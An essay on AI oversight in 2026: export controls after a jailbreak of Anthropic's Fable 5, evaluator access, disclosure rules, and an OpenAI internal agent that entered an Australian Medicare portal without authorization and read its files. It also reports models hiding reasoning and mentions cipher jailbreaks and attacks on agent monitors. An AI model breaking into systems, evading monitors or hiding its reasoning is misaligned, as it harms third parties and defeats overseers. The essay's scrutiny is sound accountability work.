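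Lutnick cited laws but did not explain the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had found several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that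 is right, the reported jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and the government published no evidence that anyone could check them against.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap.

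The legal basis is doubtful too. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners from every country. For people inside the United States, access also counts as an export only if there is a "release" of technology to a foreigner. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

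The government could reply that giving customers access amounts to releasing the model, because they can distil it from its answers. The essay objects that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt finished software, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the original code. The government has a better case about Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for a few employees and weakest for customers, who made up almost everyone it affected.

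Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a judge on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Three days later, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

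By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That aim is much broader than repairing a jailbreak.

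### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick partly relented. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company says it had shown the government the models beforehand and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default", but accepted it as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

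Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI says it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, says Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. Two White House offices had reportedly raised concerns, and the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. The criteria for choosing customers were unclear.

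CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. When Axios reported that the government had approved the release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to companies.

The official was right that no known legal order had told OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best product, and that very likely influenced its answer. Kessler linked requests to orders in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. A company may find it safer to agree to an informal request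 than to challenge it, and if it agrees, a court has little to review.

### Was the government punishing Anthropic?

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. When another department in the same administration shut down Anthropic's best models a few months later, people could reasonably suspect revenge.

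The public record doesn't establish a link between the June order and the military dispute. Neither Kessler's testimony, as S&P Global reports it, nor the officials who spoke to Fox Business connected the two. The officials did cite Anthropic's behaviour as well as the model's danger. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns and said its conduct had damaged trust. The official claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The same source said the government had at first asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving any details.

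A regulator may properly consider whether a company fixes faults quickly. But "trust" can easily come to mean that a company is agreeable, and Anthropic had publicly refused to give the government something it wanted.

The administration also restricted OpenAI's models, which is evidence against revenge as the motive. It politely made a request of one company and threatened the other with criminal penalties, but OpenAI had not yet released its model, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale around the world. The administration also restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which would be odd if it had wanted to do lasting damage. Officials could still have had mixed motives, believing in the danger but also acting more quickly against a company they disliked.

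A government's power to decide who gets access to a model can make companies more compliant, even if nobody intended it to. An executive who knows that officials can take the company's main product off the market overnight with a private letter has a reason to give way in the next argument about surveillance or weapons, whether or not any official makes the threat aloud.

### Speed and secrecy

Defenders of such powers reply that national security decisions often can't wait for hearings. If a jailbreak really unlocked a model that could build cyberattacks, every day of public argument would give attackers another day to use it, and publishing the details would teach them how. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal agreement, and that the order on Anthropic had no such review.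 The lack of review helped the government act three days after the release.

That is a good argument for letting officials act first and explain later, but not for letting them never explain. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the technique, so a description of it would have helped attackers much less. Officials could also have shown secret evidence to a judge or a congressional committee in a closed session. An emergency order that expired after, say, two weeks unless a court renewed it would let officials act almost as quickly while requiring them to justify keeping the order in place.

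Members of both parties have complained about the present arrangement. In an 18 June letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), lawmakers called the order a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

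Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and fair process based on technical facts. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September does not provide such a process. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord but notes that it leaves unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal safety standards, including independent audits before a company releases a covered model. Senators had already left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Because Congress has not yet written the rules, the government's mandate from voters carries less weight as a reason to let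 it decide who gets access.

### People who have no vote in the United States

Most people in the world can't vote for the officials who made these decisions. The June order classed them by nationality and didn't distinguish criminals from people defending a hospital's computers. Axios wrote that losing the models had stunted allied countries' cyber capabilities.

Foreign partners also waited longer. By the time the licence requirement ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations but was still "coordinating" with the government about the international members of Project Glasswing. The government evidently kept some influence over foreign access after it gave up its formal power.

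Britain's experience is the best documented. Its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing a Politico report, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. "Because they're American companies," the official explained, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

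Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that the institute did not have Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to US organisations. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Kelly (2026) describes the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

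The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the effect of the US request and said the two countries were working closely together.

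A country can be harmed by a model it has no say over. That week, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

The American policy is sensible at its core, because someone has to repair their systems first and a government will naturally put its own citizens' hospitals ahead of foreign ones. But the British institute also provides an independent check on the models. It had recorded many of the unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it answers to neither the companies nor the White House. If it gets models late or not at all, Americans lose that check too.

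### The pull of Chinese models

Refusing allies may also push them towards Chinese open-weight models. A ministry or bank that relies on an American service now knows that Washington can cut off its access at short notice. It could instead download Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, and run it on its own machines, and neither Washington nor Beijing could take that copy away. OpenAI made a milder version of this point when it said that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from "global partners who need them".

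The argument is stronger for ordinary work, where a slightly weaker model will do, than for the dangerous skills that governments most want to restrict. Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were easy, and open models generally trail the frontier by months. An ally that switched would also have to worry about faults or hidden loyalties in weights it didn't train. It might sensibly keep a Chinese model as a backup and go on using American ones. The June order lasted only 18 days, too short to show what governments would do after a long refusal.

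If many did switch, the policy would partly defeat its purpose, because the US government can order Anthropic to block a user or repair a safeguard but has no such control over a copy of Kimi in another country.

### Whether state control cures concentrated power

State control ends one kind of concentration, because a company can no longer release a dangerous model against the government's wishes. Kessler's hearing also provided some of the accountability that Bovens describes. Elected representatives demanded an explanation and criticised the answer. Anthropic's customers have no such power over Amodei. But Kessler declined to answer one important question, and the hearing took place only after the government had lifted the order.

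In all three 2026 cases, the government could use its powers to delay or stop a release, but not to make a company share a model it preferred to keep. These powers therefore do little to address the fear that companies will use secret models to entrench themselves. The June order may even have widened the gap between internal and public access for 18 days, because it took the models away from the public without barring Anthropic's American staff from using them.

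The government also gets access itself. Under the executive order, officials may use a new model for up to 30 days before any other partner and help decide who gets it next. The NSA director, who sets the threshold for this early access, leads an agency that breaks into foreign computers and would benefit from a model that is good at hacking. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but it doesn't specify them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that exclusive access could help a few people seize power, and the danger is greater if those people already command an army.

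On this evidence, state control mostly moves concentrated power from companies to the president's officials, and companies still control any models they choose to keep for internal use. State control could work better under a law that required published criteria, a quick appeal to a court, an end date for each restriction, and testers who do not answer to the president. Those conditions would restrain officials as well as companies, but the government met none of them in June.

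## Checking a company without releasing its model

The power to block a release doesn't help a government learn about a model that its developer never tries to release. Outsiders have to learn about such a model in other ways, which work better than release for some kinds of mistakes.

Outsiders have found faults that insiders missed, and their work did not require a public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States examined unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters and found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide a forbidden request in a cipher. The companies used the results to strengthen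 the filters. People who build a monitor tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, so a newcomer has a good chance of finding others.

The access a checker needs depends on the claim being checked. Testers have to run a model, preferably without its filters, to learn whether it can help someone build a weapon. They need records and interviews to learn whether staff read a monitor's alerts, or how much of the next model's code a person reviewed, and running the model would not help. Some checks, such as the search for a secret loyalty, need both. Ordinary customers can run a released model only with its filters on, and they can't see the company's records.

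### What GPT-4's customers could not find out

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. Citing competition and safety, the report left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and the make-up of the dataset.

The news site Vice collected researchers' complaints. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also wanted to know the model's environmental cost and how many hours people had spent rating its answers. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic objected that nobody could check the training data for particular biases. He suspected that OpenAI also hid the data to make itself harder to sue. Artists had been able to sue the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion partly because its training data was public and they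 could look up their own work.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision on both grounds. He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build and that many others wanted to do the same. He also called OpenAI's early openness a mistake.

Customers soon learned a lot about GPT-4's behaviour, including how often it made things up and how to trick it, but they could not learn why it behaved that way or whose writing it had been trained on. Some people had even used GPT-4 unknowingly, because Microsoft's Bing ran on it before OpenAI announced it. The public would have known even less if OpenAI had withheld the model as well as the details, so this case is not an argument against release. But a law requiring companies to release their models would not have revealed any of the missing facts.

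### Reports on models that nobody can buy

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but published a system card describing it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before staff could use it widely, and that staff reported becoming about four times as productive with it. Hardly anyone outside the company could check these claims.

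The card also came late. AI Futures Notes dates the first internal use of the model to 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They also wanted each company to have a board that oversees decisions about internal use and a team that supervises that use day to day. Officials would receive such a card early enough to act on it, but the public might never see it.

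A system card describes one model at one moment, but a company's use of AI in its own research continues between releases. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate, regular report. It would cover every model a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as doing AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train models, including models the public can also buy. They list 15 things to disclose in the report.

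| Category | What the developer would report |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on benchmarks that bear on automating AI research; the share of internal computing that goes to running internal models; where internal models are far ahead, for example in hacking |
| Use | The kinds of task; how long the models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days); the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
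| Safeguards | The monitoring and controls in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and what it would do about them; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

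If a company will not report everything, they would have it report four items first: the behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of pipeline changes that an expert reviews. They think reporting these is useful and places little burden on the company. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its models changed significantly.

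These requests are realistic, since Anthropic's September figures on its agents, monitors and computing already covered several of them. The item on the gap between internal and public models would be especially useful, because the worry about exclusive access depends on how large that gap is, and outsiders can mostly only guess now.

Charnock and colleagues accept much of the usual objection that disclosure helps rivals and attackers. A developer that reports moving its chips to internal research may frighten competitors into doing the same. A description of a monitor could help a thief or the model itself evade it. They also worry that a company required to publish its findings may stop looking for bad ones.

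Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators, as companies in other industries do with auditors. This deals fairly well with attackers, who need to know how a particular filter works and gain little from knowing that it exists. It works less well against a race between companies, because the headline number may itself be the alarming fact. They would then keep that number out of the public report, and the public would have to trust whoever reads the confidential one. Schneier's complaint about Anthropic's missing data on software flaws suggests that many people won't.

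Nobody can verify such a report without some access to the company, as Charnock and colleagues admit. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later use a written record against them. That seems optimistic, since a company that understates what its internal model can do avoids scrutiny immediately and faces consequences only if somebody finds out.

### Ten thousand outside researchers

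Kokotajlo would let outsiders use the models themselves. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he suggests that companies promise, or that governments require them, to do the following:

- give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model still in internal use, under heavy monitoring, so that they can attack it and study its alignment;
- publish the company's best internal scores on all the capabilities that matter, once its models reach an agreed level on certain benchmarks;
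- publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments;
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without clearing their posts first.

He also wants chief executives to say publicly that building AGI in secret would be wrong and that they will not do it.

Access on this scale would let researchers repeat one another's tests, which no report allows. If a company claimed that its model never hid its reasoning, hundreds of people could try to make it do so. The promise would also have covered Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. The researchers would reach the model through the developer's service, so they could not leak its weights.

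The researchers could leak nearly everything except the model's weights. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of passing dangerous answers to someone who should not have them, or of letting a rival distil the model. With ten thousand researchers, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Monitoring would catch some of these leakers, and a leak of a few answers may be tolerable, unlike a leak of the weights. For a model that can build cyberattacks, though, this arrangement is close to the restricted access Anthropic gave its vetted partners, but with far more people to vet.

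The company would also have to find the computing power, and someone would have to choose the researchers. If the company chose them, it could leave out its sharpest critics. A smaller group picked by universities or a public body might find most of the same faults with much less risk. Kokotajlo does not explain why the number should be ten thousand, and his argument would hold for any number far larger than the few dozen people who would otherwise do the checking.

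Even thousands of testers would learn little about how the company behaves. They could show that a model cheats, but not whether its makers had already noticed and carried on.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run a model. To check these procedures, an evaluator has to be there while the work is going on.

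According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish conclusions. It began doing this with METR in October. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

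METR was the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

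That last term is valuable because a reader who knows about a gap can discount the conclusions accordingly. But redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's study of Anthropic's progress, which began before these terms.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and fears that the things they never reach will matter most. Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents in August, or 5,000 for each evaluator, and nobody could read the output of that many. The evaluators can more usefully test whether the company's own monitoring works, as Rein did in his three weeks.

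OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission. But he points out that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

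An auditor compares a company's records and conduct with an agreed standard and states whether they match, whereas an evaluator looks for whatever might be wrong. Such a standard hardly exists yet for frontier AI. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how much access evaluators should have, how they should report or who should pay them.

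Who pays an auditor matters because a company can stop paying one it dislikes. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly for the evaluation. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria say evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to meet that test, but it could still lose the partnership.

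*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how checks can fail when they aren't independent of the company being checked. Enron paid the accountants Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen signed its books, and both firms collapsed. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The paper proposes that all the frontier companies pay into a common fund and that an independent body pay the evaluators from it. It also cites NASA, where separate teams with their own managers and budget check any software that could endanger astronauts.

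A common fund would solve only the problem of money. An independently funded evaluator would still need the company's permission to work in its offices, and may lose that permission if it writes harsh reports. Only a legal right of access would remove that worry.

### Employees, shareholders and courts

Employees know things that company reports leave out, such as which warnings a manager dismissed. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has prohibited developers from punishing staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem may not qualify. An outside researcher, such as someone from METR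 working on an Anthropic laptop, probably doesn't qualify either.

A whistleblower's claim is also hard to check without documents. The people who spoke to Mills in November described models that hid their reasoning, and outsiders could argue for months without establishing whether the claim was true. A regulator with the power to demand the logs could settle it quickly. Kokotajlo's suggestion that staff criticise the safety case openly would also help, since colleagues could correct a mistaken critic in public.

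Anthropic also began reporting to investors when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that its prospectus listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" first among its risks. A listed company has to publish quarterly accounts and disclose important events, and both the Securities and Exchange Commission and its shareholders can sue if it misleads them. These penalties are stronger than those in most AI laws.

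But securities law protects people who buy shares. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would care about, and an agent that harms a stranger's computers may not move the share price. Companies have four business days to report a serious cyber incident, but that rule concerns intrusions that threaten their own systems, so it probably would not cover an agent that breaks into someone else's. Nobody audits a company's safety claims, though outside accountants check its revenue figures. A company can also protect itself from lawsuits with a general warning about catastrophe, without disclosing whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's.

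OpenAI had not listed by then, so even these duties did not apply to it in the same way.

Courts can sometimes obtain information that regulators do not. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If a judge lets the case go forward, the coalition could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. But that would take years, and many such cases settle before the public sees the documents.

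### What the law requires

By December 2026 developers faced several sets of rules, but the strictest public duties applied to models they released.

| Duty | Where it comes from | What triggers it | Who gets the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report with a catastrophic risk assessment | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Release | The public |
| Safety framework that covers internal use | SB 53; RAISE Act | Being a large frontier developer | The public |
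| Quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | SB 53; RAISE Act | Internal use | The state, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | SB 53 | The incident, whether or not the model is public | The state |
| Notification, testing, risk reduction and security | EU AI Act | Offering the model in the EU | EU regulators |
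| Model report that includes how the developer uses the model itself | EU code of practice | Offering the model in the EU | EU regulators |
| Report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days | EU code of practice | The incident | EU regulators |
| Certification by a private body that the state has licensed | California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The developer's decision to apply | The certifying body |
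| Work with independent auditors or evaluators | White House accord | The company's own promise | Whoever the company and its auditor agree on |

According to AI Futures Notes, the release report required by California's SB 53 applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 calculations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

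As introduced, SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations lists a similar idea, in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors licensed by governments. Competition might make the supervisors efficient, or it might make them lenient, since developers could choose the least demanding one. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, so a developer may have to report similar facts to several states on different terms.

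The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Moran reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. Neither the White House accord nor the June executive order on early government access has any penalties.

AI Futures Notes objects that duties triggered by release give companies a reason to keep models internal. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among policies that could widen the gap between internal and public models. Suppose a developer must spend an extra month on assessments before it can sell a model, but can use the model immediately to build the next one. The delay reduces its sales without slowing its research, which gives a developer already unsure about selling the model another reason not to.

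This effect is probably small under the present laws. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 before any of them existed, so a developer's extra work is mostly in the details. SB 53's quarterly summaries also cover internal use, which the post does not mention. The more serious problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that a company that releases a model has to report publicly, while one that keeps it internal reports only to officials, in confidence. If legislators required models to pass a test before release but not before internal use, companies would have a much stronger incentive to keep them internal.

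The remedy is to tie duties to something other than release, such as training a model above a certain size or using it for AI research. Charnock and colleagues' 90-day report would work this way. Courts may also be able to solve part of the problem without new legislation. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most use "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release. Some explicitly include internal use.

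The post similarly complains that legal liability would delay releases without affecting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. But internal use did cause direct harm in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face and the Australian government each had good reason to want compensation for what an unreleased model did.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research spending on medicines as part of a test. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then found a way to run its own instructions, without a password, on the server of a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

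Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds several steps to that account. All dates are in Australian time, so the break-in falls a day later than in American accounts.

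| Date | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of test and training runs | OpenAI |
| Earlier in September | Altman meets Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, who later says Altman did not mention it | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI |
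| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in their daily check | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | Two agencies |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute | The government |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | The government |
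| By 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell anyone in Australia. The company learned what had happened about 55 days in, and took another 29 days to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying it spent the interval "validating and investigating the facts".

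A legal deadline could have shortened only the last 29 days. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A 24-hour deadline would have saved four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 55 days, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It reviewed its old runs because of the attack on Hugging Face, and might never have found the break-in otherwise.

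SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline probably would not have applied, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. An agent reading Medicare statistics falls well below that threshold. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to California, and none of the duties in the table requires a developer to tell the victim. A release report would not have helped either, because this was an internal model without the usual public safeguards.

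OpenAI's own rules were no better suited to the case. On 16 September, six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, none of which concerned Australia. The framework puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as it can. Delaying public notice is reasonable because announcing an unrepaired flaw invites other people to exploit it, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

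The rule that would have made the most difference is therefore that a developer should tell a system's owner within a day or two of learning that its agent has entered the system, even if it has not finished investigating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, more or less conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify the affected parties immediately. He also supported mandatory reporting. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had handled its response.

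The Australian side lost time too. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The news then took over a week to reach the prime minister's office. A notification rule needs someone available to receive the notice, such as a duty officer whose number every developer has.

Embedded evaluators might have noticed in spring that nobody was searching the billions of runs for break-ins, though they could hardly have spotted a single break-in among so many runs themselves. An evaluator who learned of the incident in August could also have asked every week why Australia still did not know.

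Australia's parliament got further than most outsiders do. It questioned an executive in public and obtained the government's correspondence. It could also verify part of OpenAI's account, because the victim of a break-in has its own server records. But Altman declined to appear, and months later the legal consequences were still uncertain. The government had set up a taskforce, asked whether anyone had broken the law, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027.

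### Who can stop a model?

Most of these instruments carry no consequences, the last part of accountability as Bovens defined it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call accountability without consequences "answerability". For example, METR can ask Anthropic a hard question and publish the reply, but it cannot make Anthropic halt a training run.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison omits the features that make bank supervision work. The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning and then to an order. And a supervisor whom the bank ignores can freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose a similar power for evaluators over a short, published list of actions:

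- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.

Two of these would apply even if a company kept its model internal. An evaluator with the third power might have prevented the break-in at Medicare if it had known that OpenAI's test gave agents access to the open internet.

A company could grant these powers by contract before any law required it. American banks did something like this before the country had a central bank. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed. Banks needed the clearing house to do business, but no frontier developer needs METR in that way. A developer that disliked an order to stop could let the contract lapse. If it obeyed, it would have to stop while its rivals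 carried on, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for so little at first.

For now they want companies to publish answers to three questions. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer includes a person's name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to call a halt that someone has used or tested, and if the company has never stopped anything, it should say so.

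Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He may well mean it, but he gave no number or date and did not say who decides when the company is confident enough, so an outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

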